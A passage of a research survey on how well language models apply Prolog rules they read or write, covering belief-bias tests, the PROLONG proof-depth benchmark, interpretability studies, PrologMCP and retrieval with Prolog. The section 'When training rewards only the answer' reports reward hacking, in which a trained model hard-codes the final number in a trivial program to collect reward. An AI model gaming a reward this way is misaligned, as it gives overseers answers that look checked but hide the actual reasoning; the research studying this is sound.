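Changing the words made almost no difference for the best models. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on about one syllogism in five when the words changed. Llama 3.2 3B was consistent mainly because it called most arguments invalid, whatever the words.

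Poddar and colleagues also measure belief bias, the difference in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and believability agree and those where they conflict. It was below 2 points for the four best models, 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. But the researchers counted every conclusion with invented words as unbelievable, which distorts the measure. By their totals, a model that called every argument invalid would be right on 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief agree and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict. It would show a bias of 52 points even though it ignored the words completely. The comparison with invented words is better evidence about the effect of names.

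These arguments were short, and each contained everything the model needed. The results don't show that arbitrary names would have as little effect on a strong model working from a file with hundreds of relations.

### Has anyone tested Prolog notation by itself?

There seems to be no study that isolates Prolog notation from the content it carries. Two studies of similar notations come closest. (Which formal language a model should write for a solver is a separate question, which *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) addresses.)

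*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) tested models on answer set programming, a relative of Prolog with similar rules, and presented the tasks either in symbols or as text. The models' average score for deciding what follows from a program was 67.2% with symbols and 70.4% with text. For checking a proposed solution, the scores were 64.5% with symbols and 64.9% with text. The models did slightly better with symbols when producing complete solutions, getting 24.0% exactly right compared with 22.4% with text.

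In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) tested small models on the same logic problems in English and several formal notations, one of them similar to Prolog. On the P-FOLIO collection, Gemma 2 2B had an F1 of 0.40 with the Prolog-like notation and 0.35 with English. When the prompt also described the type of problem and gave an example, English rose to 0.46 and the Prolog-like notation fell to 0.34. With three possible answers, guessing would score about 0.33, so the model may have had little ability to solve the problems in either notation. In the printed example of the Prolog-like notation, the condition comes before the conclusion, while a Prolog rule has the conclusion first, so a model that had learned Prolog might interpret such rules backwards.

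A direct test could use the confusion relations between fallacies. A program would write the same pairs in Prolog, as triples and as sentences from a fixed template. Each version would come in two forms, one with readable names and one with codes and a list explaining them. The instructions, the candidate set, the required answer format and the order of the facts would stay the same. Two further conditions, one with no relations and one with randomly chosen pairs, would show whether the models used the content of the relations at all.

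The test would need more than the 232 statements of the original experiment. Suppose that two notations lead to different results, one right and one wrong, on 10% of the statements, and that one notation is 3 points more accurate. A paired test would need about 870 statements to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 232, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 points or more. FALLACIES has enough unused arguments, since using 232 of them to collect the confusions would leave 1,856 for the test.

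Rules would need a separate comparison between Prolog and English, because plain triples can't express a rule with variables. The English version would have to state the scope of each rule and what a missing fact means, or the two versions would again differ in content.

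## How reliably can a model follow rules that it only reads?

A model that reads a rule has to apply it without an interpreter, whatever the notation. Recent models can usually do this when an answer depends on one relation or a short chain of rules. Their accuracy falls as the number of checks grows, and most did no better than guessing on long Prolog programs.

### A derivation in three steps

A model needs only one line of a file to find out what contextomy is often mistaken for. In a chain of rules, each result determines what to look for next, so one mistake can make all the later results wrong. The program below is adapted from an example in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026).

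```prolog
t(X)    :- u(X).
q(X, Y) :- r(X), t(Y).
p(X, Y) :- q(Y, X), s(X).

r(o2).
s(o1).
u(o1).
```

The query `?- p(o1, o2).` is true, and its proof applies three rules:

1. In the rule for `p`, X is o1 and Y is o2. The conditions are therefore `q(o2, o1)` and `s(o1)`, and the file contains `s(o1)`.
2. In the rule for `q`, X is now o2 and Y is o1. The conditions are `r(o2)`, which is in the file, and `t(o1)`.
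3. The rule for `t` requires `u(o1)`, which is also in the file.

The rule for `p` swaps its arguments. A reader who overlooks this looks for `q(o1, o2)`, which requires `r(o1)`, a fact that is not in the file. A reader who notices the swap can still end up looking for `r(o1)` by assuming that X means o1 in the second rule too, although a Prolog variable keeps its value only within one use of a rule. In a long file, a reader who avoids both mistakes may still miss `r(o2)`. All three mistakes lead to the wrong answer, "unprovable".

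A reader can also make a mistake and still answer correctly. The query `?- p(o2, o1).` is false because the file lacks `s(o2)`, and a reader who forgets the swap will still answer "false".

### Looking up one fact and testing one rule

A Prolog interpreter finds a fact by matching names, but Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that small language models rely heavily on a fact's position in the list. The models read lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou recorded how their internal states, the numbers they compute while reading, changed when the question was about Bob instead of Alice. Adding the average change to a model's internal states as it read a question about a new list, with other names and foods, often made it answer with the second fact of that list.

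With four facts per list, such edits produced the intended answer in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma 3 4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random changes of the same size almost never produced it. The first fact was the easiest to reach, and the internal positions of later facts were closer together. But these lists were very short, and Canedo found no effect of order when newer models read about 50 triples.

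In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) examined a single rule: if the number is greater than 5, output "dog", otherwise "cat". They copied a model's internal state at one layer from one run into another. If the copied state came from a run whose number failed the condition, the answer nearly always flipped. If it came from a run where the rule's outputs were swapped but the condition still held, the answer stayed the same. That layer therefore represented whether the condition was true, not which word to output.

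The result met the researchers' criterion in 17 of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages. This is causal evidence that models test a condition given in the prompt. But every prompt also contained eight worked examples, so a model could have inferred the condition from those without the written rule.

Models find it harder to look up information after reasoning. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a large table of keys and values. Either the prompt named the key, or the model had to solve a maths problem to find it. All five retrieved values much less accurately after the maths problem, although they still solved the problems well. They often made up a value even when the researchers inserted the correct key and the start of the entry into the answer, so the models were largely failing at copying. A similar failure could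 make a model miss a fact in the middle of a proof, but the experiment doesn't show whether larger models have the same weakness.

### How PROLONG builds longer proofs

Al-Negheimish and colleagues created PROLONG, a collection of Prolog programs, to measure accuracy on longer proofs. For each program, the generator works as follows:

1. It starts from a query that should succeed, such as `p(o1, o2)`, and writes a rule for `p` with a random number of conditions, usually about two.
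2. It writes a rule for each condition in the same way, with new predicates, until every branch ends in a fact. One branch has the full depth, and the others may stop earlier.
3. It copies the facts for a different set of objects and changes one argument in one copy. The corresponding query about these objects now has no proof.
4. It shuffles all the rules and facts.

Each program has one provable and one unprovable query, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, which makes 2,400 queries. The programs have no recursion or negation, and each predicate has at most one rule, so there are never alternative rules to try. SWI-Prolog confirmed the answers and took about half a second for the largest programs.

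The depth figures understate the task because most rules have several conditions, so the proof branches and every branch has to succeed. The interpreter's traces for provable queries have three lines per predicate, which fits a proof that visits each predicate once. The number of predicates therefore gives the number of goals in a full proof. If a reader handles each goal correctly with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* goals without a mistake is *r*^*n*. The last column shows this chance for *r* = 0.999, and the other figures are medians.

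| Depth | Rules | Facts | Input tokens | Goals in a full proof | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 | 21 | 98% |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 | 229 | 80% |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 | 1,557 | 21% |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 | 4,255 | 1.4% |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 | 5,604 | 0.4% |

Even a reader who makes one mistake in a thousand goals would almost never complete a proof at depth 22.

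### Where accuracy collapsed

The researchers tested eight reasoning models from five families, all from February to April 2026. Every model scored near 100% at low depths, so they all understood the notation. Beyond depth 10, most approached chance. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20.

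Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response, and the Qwen models up to 82,000. The Qwen3.5 models often reached their limit without giving an answer, even at depth 10. Al-Negheimish and colleagues note that a higher limit might improve accuracy, especially at greater depths.

But four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, stopped far below the limit, averaging fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that leaves fewer than four tokens per goal, which isn't enough to write `q(o2, o1)`. These models can't have written out the whole proof, and they probably skipped many of the checks, as the models in the fallacy study seem to have done.

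As of December 2026, no PROLONG results for later models seem to have appeared. The depth at which accuracy collapses has probably risen since April, but no one has measured how far.

### Depth or length?

Deeper programs in PROLONG are also longer, with a correlation of 0.97, so the main results can't show whether depth or length causes the errors. The researchers therefore generated 50 more programs of depth 10 and asked about goals at different depths within each one. In the program above, for example, `p(o1, o2)` needs three rules, `t(o1)` needs one and `u(o1)` needs none, but the model reads the same file each time.

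They ran this test on DeepSeek V4 Pro and three Qwen models. The table compares the four models' average accuracy on the original programs and on the shared ones, whose median length was 2,604 tokens at every depth.

| Depth of the query | Original programs | Tokens in original programs | Shared programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
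| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

With the file held constant, accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10, so depth matters by itself. The first row shows that accuracy also falls with a longer file. For a query of depth 0, a model only has to check whether one fact is present, and accuracy was almost 14 points lower when that fact was among hundreds of others. A strong model would probably lose less, because one of the four models has only 4 billion parameters and some of the errors may have been unfinished answers.

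In a regression on the shared programs, length and depth also both reduced the odds of a correct answer. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied those odds by about 0.58 for length (coefficient −0.54) and 0.70 for depth (coefficient −0.36). The effect of length is less certain here, because longer programs of the same maximum depth also branch more.

Longer inputs can make a model less accurate even when the added text is empty. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy dropped by 24.2% on longer inputs, although it could still retrieve the relevant evidence. Accuracy also fell when the added text was mostly blank space.

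### Answering "unprovable"

As the programs grew beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable", whether or not a proof existed. GPT-5.5 showed the same tendency, but more weakly.

At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so a test with only unprovable queries would have made it look more reliable than it was. Its reasoning identified the fact that was actually missing in only 11% of these correct answers.

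GPT-5.5 got 84 unprovable queries right at depth 22. Al-Negheimish and colleagues sorted its explanations as follows:

| Explanation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Named the fact that was missing | 34 |
| Named something else as missing, although it was provable | 21 |
| Gave a vague or incomplete proof | 15 |
| Gave only the answer | 14 |

The 21 answers in the second row were right for a wrong reason. The last two rows are less clear, because OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the summary may omit a correct step. GPT-5.5 itself sorted the answers, and the researchers checked a tenth of the failure reasons by hand.

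When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable query, its proof typically began correctly but then included a false statement that a fact or rule was missing from the file. Under Prolog's closed-world assumption, overlooking a line leads to the same answer as if the line were absent, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Shorter proofs

PROLONG's deepest programs are far larger than most files people would put in a prompt. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) tested models on short logic problems in English with 1 to 20 mandatory steps, which every proof must include under the chosen inference rules. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from the premises, contradicted them or was undetermined. The table gives accuracy on the problems where the statement followed from the premises or contradicted them.

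| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash made no mistakes, whereas V4 Pro, from the same family, failed almost every long proof in PROLONG. Proof size probably explains the difference, since a proof of 20 steps is tiny compared with one of 5,604 goals. But gpt-oss-120b made errors even with a short file. Its wrong answers were usually "undetermined", and in every error that the researchers traced by hand, the premise it reported as missing was in the text.

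A test's stated depth can also exaggerate its difficulty. In FLD×2, another collection of logic problems, those labelled depth 5 had only about two steps that every proof needed. FLD×2 also expresses general rules with words such as "something", which models sometimes took to mean one particular thing. When Juran and colleagues changed this to "everything", accuracy rose by 7 points for gpt-oss-120b and 5 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, though both gains are near the limit of what chance could produce. A Prolog rule with a variable avoids this ambiguity.

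### When Prolog supplies the answer key

In PROLONG, the interpreter determines the right answer exactly. Prolog gives a weaker guarantee in Xu and colleagues' fallacy tests because a language model supplied many of the facts, and the researchers acknowledge that some labels may be wrong.

The rule for contextomy can also produce labels that are open to dispute. In one example, someone takes "time is money" literally and concludes that time passes more slowly in poor countries. The facts satisfy the rule, but equivocation would also be a defensible label. On the generated sentences, the nine models tested recognised contextomy only 4% of the time on average. They recognised inverse error, which concludes "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B", 83% of the time. On real Reddit posts, they recognised inverse error just 9% of the time, though the collection contains very few examples. A formal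 answer key can therefore produce consistent labels without making the test representative of ordinary arguments.

### Does the model use the triples it receives?

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model used the supplied knowledge or its own memory. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside Llama 2 7B for signs of which source it was using as it answered 5,000 questions about films. Each prompt contained up to 20 triples, including those connecting the question to the right answer.

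They calculated two numbers for each answer. The first concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next word. It is the share of attention on the connecting triples minus the share on everything else. The other is an alignment score, which measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the relevant triples:

alignment = (1/*T*) Σ*ₜ* max*ᵢ* cos(*hₜ*, *gᵢ*)

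Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, *hₜ* is the internal state at token *t*, and *gᵢ* is the model's representation of triple *i*. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The table splits the answers at the median of each measure and gives the share of wrong answers in each half. The two-step questions came from a separate collection.

| Attention on connecting triples | Alignment | Wrong, one-step questions | Wrong, two-step questions |
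|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

Low alignment went with more errors at either level of attention. Attention was less consistently related to errors. When alignment was low, high attention went with fewer errors on one-step questions but many more on two-step questions.

Li and colleagues interpret high attention on the connecting triples as reliance on a shortcut, and low alignment as a sign that the model falls back on its memory. But on a one-step question, the connecting triple contains the answer, so a careful reader would concentrate on it too. Low alignment could also result from the error, since a wrong answer resembles the triples containing the right answer less than a correct one would. Each measure alone was only weakly related to correctness, with absolute correlations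 of 0.05 and 0.15. The researchers found the same general pattern in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but they didn't change anything inside the models, so the study can't show what caused the errors.

### Can researchers isolate a category inside the model?

An experiment that changes a model's internal state can provide stronger evidence. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) ran such an experiment on two ontological relations, "instance of" and "subclass of", using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Without intervention, the models named the right category for 89% to 95% of the items. The researchers tested whether these answers depended on a distinct internal representation of the category.

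For example, Amsterdam is a city and Australia is a country. The researchers trained a method to find the part of the model's internal state that represents the category, then replaced that part for Amsterdam with Australia's. If the method worked perfectly, the model would now classify Amsterdam as a country but still place it in the Netherlands.

The best configuration for "instance of" changed the category as intended in 58% of cases and preserved the other information in 76%. For "subclass of", the figures were 54% and 59%. The main score averages these two rates, giving 0.667 for "instance of" and 0.565 for "subclass of". Leaving the model unchanged would score about 0.5, because it would change no categories but preserve all other answers, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

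The experiment shows that researchers can influence a model's category judgments by changing its internals, but can't yet separate those judgments cleanly from its other knowledge about a thing. Either the model stores the two together or the methods are too imprecise. The prompts contained no ontology, so the results concern knowledge from training, not the use of a supplied file. To test a file, researchers could change one relation in it, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and see whether the answer and the internal state change accordingly. KAPING's false triples about Alex Chilton were a small version of this test that covered only the answer.

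### Files for classification

None of these experiments had a model classify texts with the help of a file, but they indicate which parts of that task are risky. With a file of confusion relations, the model usually needs one or two lookups, starting from its first guess. If it also has to work out that the accent fallacy is informal, it applies one rule. Current models should therefore rarely fail because the chain of reasoning is too long.

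A model is more likely to miss a line when it has to apply more of them. Suppose it handles each relevant line correctly 99% of the time. If it needs two lines, it gets both right 98% of the time. If it has to apply all 28 rules in a prompt, the average number in Gupta and colleagues' Flipkart experiment, it gets everything right only about 75% of the time. Selecting only the relations that concern the current candidates, as their program did, therefore shortens the file and gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

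The author of a file can remove other sources of error in advance:

- State a confusion in both directions if it holds in both, so that the model finds it under either name.
- Keep the arguments of related predicates in the same order.
- Write out conclusions that would otherwise require a chain of rules, such as `informal(accent)`.

It also helps to have the model quote the line it used, because a program can then check whether that line is in the file. If the output lists no confusions for a category, the program can search the file for the category's name. Without this search, a category whose relations the model missed looks the same as one that is easy to recognise.

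Some classification tasks require long chains of inference, for instance when a category depends on legal conditions with exceptions and definitions in other clauses. For those tasks, it is safer to run the inference in an interpreter, provided that the translation into rules is correct.

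## When is it better to run the Prolog program than to let the model read it?

Running the program is better when the model can translate a problem into Prolog more reliably than it can reason through the problem itself. On very long chains of rules, the translation doesn't have to be very reliable to meet this condition, since most models did little better than guessing on the largest PROLONG programs. On short problems, strong models now make so few mistakes that an interpreter would improve their accuracy only slightly. An interpreter also can't help decide what a sentence means, because the model does that before the program runs.

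### A program can run and still be wrong

The model translates the text and the question into a program, the interpreter searches for a proof, and the result goes back to the model. Of these steps, only the search is exact. Suppose a club has the rule "Only members may vote", and Anna is a member. The rule excludes everyone who isn't a member, but it doesn't promise every member a vote, since there could also be an age limit. A model might nevertheless write this program, which is an illustration:

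```prolog
is_member(anna).
may_vote(X) :- is_member(X).
```

The query `?- may_vote(anna).` returns `true`. The program has no errors and the inference is sound, but the rule now means "All members may vote." A more faithful translation only says who may not vote:

```prolog
is_member(anna).
may_not_vote(X) :- \+ is_member(X).
```

The sign `\+` means "cannot be proved". This version doesn't define `may_vote`, so the same query gives an unknown procedure error in SWI-Prolog. A model might remove the error by adding the false rule, so error messages can lead a model away from a correct translation as well as towards one.

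For this reason, it helps to measure two things separately:

overall accuracy = share of programs that run × share of those that give the right answer.

Error messages mainly raise the share of programs that run. In *Beyond Self-Refinement* (2026), GPT-4 translated problems from FOLIO, a partly expert-written collection, into programs for the theorem prover Prover9. Revising the programs with the prover's feedback did not improve accuracy, which levelled off at 77.94%. Selecting between the original and the revised program raised it to 79.90%, about four more problems if the test set had the usual 204.

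### Logic-LM and early work with Prolog

Logic-LM, a system from 2023, had a language model translate each problem into a program for one of four solvers, including Pyke, a Python rule engine used in place of Prolog. The system could return error messages to the model so that it could correct the program. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) points out that Logic-LM guessed at random when a program didn't run, so some of its correct answers were guesses.

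In *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024) had GPT-4 write Prolog for new puzzles and repeated the request until the code ran. One puzzle asks for a four-digit number that meets several conditions, including that one digit is four times another. When GPT-4 reasoned in text, it answered 9731 and justified this by saying that 3 is four times 1. When it wrote the conditions in Prolog instead, the interpreter found the correct number, 9821.

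On puzzles of this kind, which leave many possibilities to check, GPT-4 improved from 8% to 100%. On puzzles that required updating a list according to instructions, it improved from 8% to only 67%. The researchers explain that such updates need little deduction, so the model has to work out most of the procedure itself. Each group had only 12 test puzzles, and current models are far better at reasoning in text. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi also warned that a model can write coherent but incorrect code, which makes errors hard to detect.

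### PrologMCP

PrologMCP, the server that Mensfelt and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which AI agents find and call tools. Its nine tools let an agent load a program, run a query, see the clauses of a predicate, replace a single predicate, run tests and get a proof as a tree.

Some of these tools address faults that make plain Prolog awkward for a model. If the model asks about a predicate that doesn't exist, the server suggests similar names, which could reveal a mismatch between names such as `accent` and `accent_fallacy`. Queries have limits on time and depth, so a rule that calls itself forever can't block the agent. The program also stays loaded between calls, so the model can add to it or correct it without resending all of it.

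The researchers tested the system on 400 problems from PARARULE-Plus, a computer-generated collection. A typical problem has about twenty short sentences, such as "Bob is thin" and "If someone is thin and small then they are short", followed by a statement to judge. The proofs have a depth of two to five. The table gives accuracy and the average cost per problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
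|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 98.8% | 849 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 100% | 957 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 100% | 1,426 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 76.2% | 655 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 99.8% | 1,548 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 100% | 1,189 | 4.2 |

Claude did no better with Prolog than with reasoning, and Prolog used about 50% more tokens. From depth 2 to depth 5, Claude's token use grew by 338 with Prolog and by 211 with reasoning, so the gap widened on deeper problems. Prolog made a large difference for GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 with Prolog was also faster and cheaper than o4-mini. But o4-mini is a different model, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Prolog.

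The errors of the stronger systems came from the benchmark's unusual treatment of negation. Inside a rule, "not dull" means only that the text doesn't state that someone is dull, even if other rules imply it. In one problem, the text implies that Charlie is dull without stating it. Under that problem's rules, anyone who is "not dull" is kind, and kind people are smart, so the benchmark counts "Charlie is smart" as true. o4-mini made its only error here, working out that Charlie is dull and answering "false", as many readers would.

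A literal translation into Prolog would have done worse, because the rules in this problem are circular and the search would never end. The researchers avoided this by prompting the model to record each stated fact a second time, in a form such as `initially(sad, anne)`, and to test every negation in a rule only against these copies.

They then collected 200 problems on which this convention changes the answer or prevents ordinary Prolog from finishing. With reasoning, Claude scored 95% and o4-mini 94%, although the prompt for these two models also explained the convention. With Prolog, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 99%. This suggests that a program applies an unfamiliar convention more consistently than a model does. However, the correct answer to all 200 problems is "false", and the system also answers "false" whenever the query fails. A misspelled name in the program could therefore produce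 the right answer by accident if the statement to judge is positive.

GPT-4.1 with Prolog still got two of the 200 wrong, both at depth 4, and Mensfelt and colleagues don't explain what went wrong in those programs. Every problem produced a working program at the first attempt, so the study barely tested the tools for finding and repairing errors. Unlike contracts and news articles, the benchmark's sentences follow a few fixed patterns, and the prompt showed how to translate them.

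### The choice of formal language

A model can translate the same problem into several formal languages, some harder for it to write than others. *Intermediate Languages Matter* compares four of them with seven models. None is Prolog, but two, Pyke and answer set programming (ASP), are related to it. The other two are notations for first-order logic, which has symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". One is the text format of NLTK, a Python library. The other, FOL, uses the standard logical symbols, which a program converts to NLTK's format. Prover9 solves the problems written in either notation.

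The researchers used 500 problems from ProntoQA and 600 from ProofWriter, both generated collections, and eight versions of the prompt. The table gives average accuracy for five of the seven models and for all seven.

| Model | Pyke | ASP | NLTK | FOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.8% | 61.0% | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 39.9% | 35.0% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 6.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
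| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.2% | 78.3% | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3% | 88.8% | 80.3% | 85.5% |
| All seven models | 45.8% | 53.9% | 60.4% | 65.3% |

(The results for the individual models imply overall averages of about 51% for ASP and 63% for NLTK, which leaves the order unchanged.)

First-order logic did best on average, but the choice of symbolic language mattered most for small models. Llama answered correctly about eight times as often with NLTK as with ASP, while DeepSeek-R1 did best with ASP. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that a model writes a language better if its training data included more of it, but they did not test this.

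Models made different mistakes in each language. In Pyke, they left out line breaks. In ASP, which has two kinds of negation, they combined the two in ways the language doesn't allow. In first-order logic, they misplaced brackets or used the same predicate first with one argument and then with two. Prover9 rejects a predicate used both ways, but Prolog treats the two uses as separate predicates and reports no error if the program defines both.

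Formal languages also differ in what they can express. The researchers used FOLIO only with first-order logic because its problems are practically impossible to encode in standard logic programming. For instance, an ordinary Prolog rule can't have "this person is either a teacher or a student" as its conclusion.

A solver helped small models most. GPT-4o mini's best result was 84.0% with step-by-step reasoning in English and 100% with first-order logic. DeepSeek-V3 had almost no room to improve, going from 99.8% to 100%. The comparison also favours the solver, because the best result for each formal language was chosen from 16, and the best for step-by-step reasoning from only two.

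### Names and comments in a program

The earliest version of the research, by Beiser and Penz, tested different forms of the worked example in the prompt. It used only GPT-4o mini, with ASP and Pyke. One form replaced the predicate names with codes such as `p1` and `p2`. The others kept the names and successively added code formatting and comments that repeated the original sentences. The table gives the share of all problems that the system solved.

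| Worked example | ProntoQA, ASP | ProntoQA, Pyke | ProofWriter, ASP | ProofWriter, Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 42.4% | 41.6% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| Names | 70.4% | 75.4% | 54.8% | 47.3% |
| Names and code formatting | 81.2% | 93.8% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| Names, formatting and comments | 95.6% | 91.0% | 69.8% | 58.0% |

In a later version of the study, which covers more languages and models, names that match the text still helped on average, but comments and code formatting had no apparent effect. The gains in the last two rows may therefore be specific to GPT-4o mini.

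A likely reason the names helped is that the model can copy `wumpus` from a sentence such as "Each tumpus is a wumpus", whereas with codes it has to remember throughout that `p1` stands for "wumpus". The names probably didn't help by evoking knowledge of the world, because they raised accuracy by 28 and 34 points on ProntoQA, where such made-up words mean nothing to the model, but only by about 5 on ProofWriter, which uses ordinary words.

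With codes, 86% of the ASP programs for ProntoQA ran, but only 49% of those answered their true-or-false question correctly, which is no better than guessing.

### When training rewards only the answer

A model can also learn to write Prolog through training. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 1,750 school maths problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of solution more likely.

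The simplest scoring system rewarded the correct number, some typical Prolog syntax and the required layout. Consider a problem in which a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break. The model could calculate 3 × 12 in English and then write this program (both programs here are illustrations, and the curly brackets mark arithmetic for Prolog to solve):

```prolog
solve(X) :- {X = 36 - 5}.
```

Or it could put the whole problem into Prolog:

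```prolog
boxes(3).
eggs_per_box(12).
broken(5).
solve(X) :- boxes(B), eggs_per_box(E), broken(K), {X = B * E - K}.
```

Both programs return 31 and get the same reward for correctness. The longer one is easier to audit, because a reader can compare each number with the text, but it also gives the model more chances to misspell a name or leave a variable without a value. If short programs fail less often, they get more reward on average, and training favours them. The model then reasons in English and leaves only the last calculation to Prolog.

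Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. They wanted the model to reason in Prolog, but the reward for correctness depended only on the final number.

They therefore tried a fuller scoring system, which also rewarded structure and similarity to a reference program, and gave less credit when `solve` hard-coded a number. They combined the scoring systems with several prompts. The table shows results on 375 validation problems, with up to 20 attempts per problem to get a program that returned a number.

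| Prompt | Reward | Correct | Met the test for structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered reasoning steps | Simple | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Numbered reasoning steps | Fuller | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| Every number as a named fact | Simple | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| Every number as a named fact | Fuller | 62.4% | 90.4% |
| Review of reasoning before coding | Simple | 88.5% | 1.3% |
| Review of reasoning before coding | Fuller | 87.7% | 91.5% |

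The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and how easily people can audit the programs. The trade-off was small for the review prompt with the fuller reward, which combined high structure with an accuracy only 2.1 points below the best, a difference of eight problems. The gap was larger when the model had a single attempt, where this combination scored 72.0%, compared with 85.3% for numbered steps with the simple reward.

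The simple reward also didn't always lead the model to reason outside Prolog. When the prompt required every number to be a named fact, nearly all the programs kept their structure, but many more of them gave wrong answers. Both the prompt and the reward influenced where the model reasoned.

"Auditable" may be too strong a word for what the researchers measured. They counted a program as auditable if it defined at least one predicate besides `solve` and contained at least one arithmetic constraint. They did not check whether a person could find mistakes in it.

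The study also does not show that Prolog made the model more accurate, because it did not compare the model with a version trained to solve the problems in plain text. The best version scored 80.2% on the official test set. The larger Qwen2.5-7B has a published score of 91.6%.

Any model that calls Prolog as a tool can take the same shortcut, with or without such training. A user can check whether the program contains the reasoning by changing one fact from the problem and running the program again. With 4 boxes instead of 3, the longer program returns 43, but the shorter one has no line for the number of boxes that the user could change.

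### Prolog as a plan for retrieval

So far, the interpreter has worked on facts that were already in the problem. Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *π-CoT*, used Prolog for questions whose facts are scattered over many documents. One of their examples asks for the wife of the Hogwarts teacher of Defence Against the Dark Arts who is also a werewolf. In slightly different notation, the query is:

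```prolog
?- defence_teacher(X, hogwarts), werewolf(X), wife(X, Y).
```

The system takes the conditions one at a time:

1. It turns `defence_teacher(X, hogwarts)` into an English question, searches the documents, and has the model extract the names. Each name becomes a Prolog fact. The books have seven such teachers.
2. For each teacher, it checks whether the documents describe a werewolf. Only Lupin remains.
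3. It looks for Lupin's wife and finds Tonks.
4. The model receives the retrieved passages, the facts as English notes, and Prolog's answer, and writes the final answer.

Prolog tracks which candidates remain, and the model does the reading. Wan and colleagues tested this approach with Llama 3.3 70B on 500 questions from each of three Wikipedia-based collections, comparing it with a single search and with IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning in English and searching. F1 here measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

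| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 52.6 | 40.4 | 18.1 | 2,400–3,700 |
| IRCoT | 52.9 | 42.5 | 24.5 | 45,000–62,000 |
| π-CoT | 59.1 | 57.5 | 25.7 | 15,000–22,000 |

π-CoT was clearly more accurate than both alternatives only on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It used about a third as many tokens as IRCoT because each step has its own short prompt.

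Part of π-CoT's advantage came from better searches. For 150 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a single search found none of the passages that the dataset marks as evidence. Searching separately for each condition found at least one such passage for 34 of those questions. When π-CoT found no such passages, its lead was much smaller, and on MuSiQue it fell behind IRCoT.

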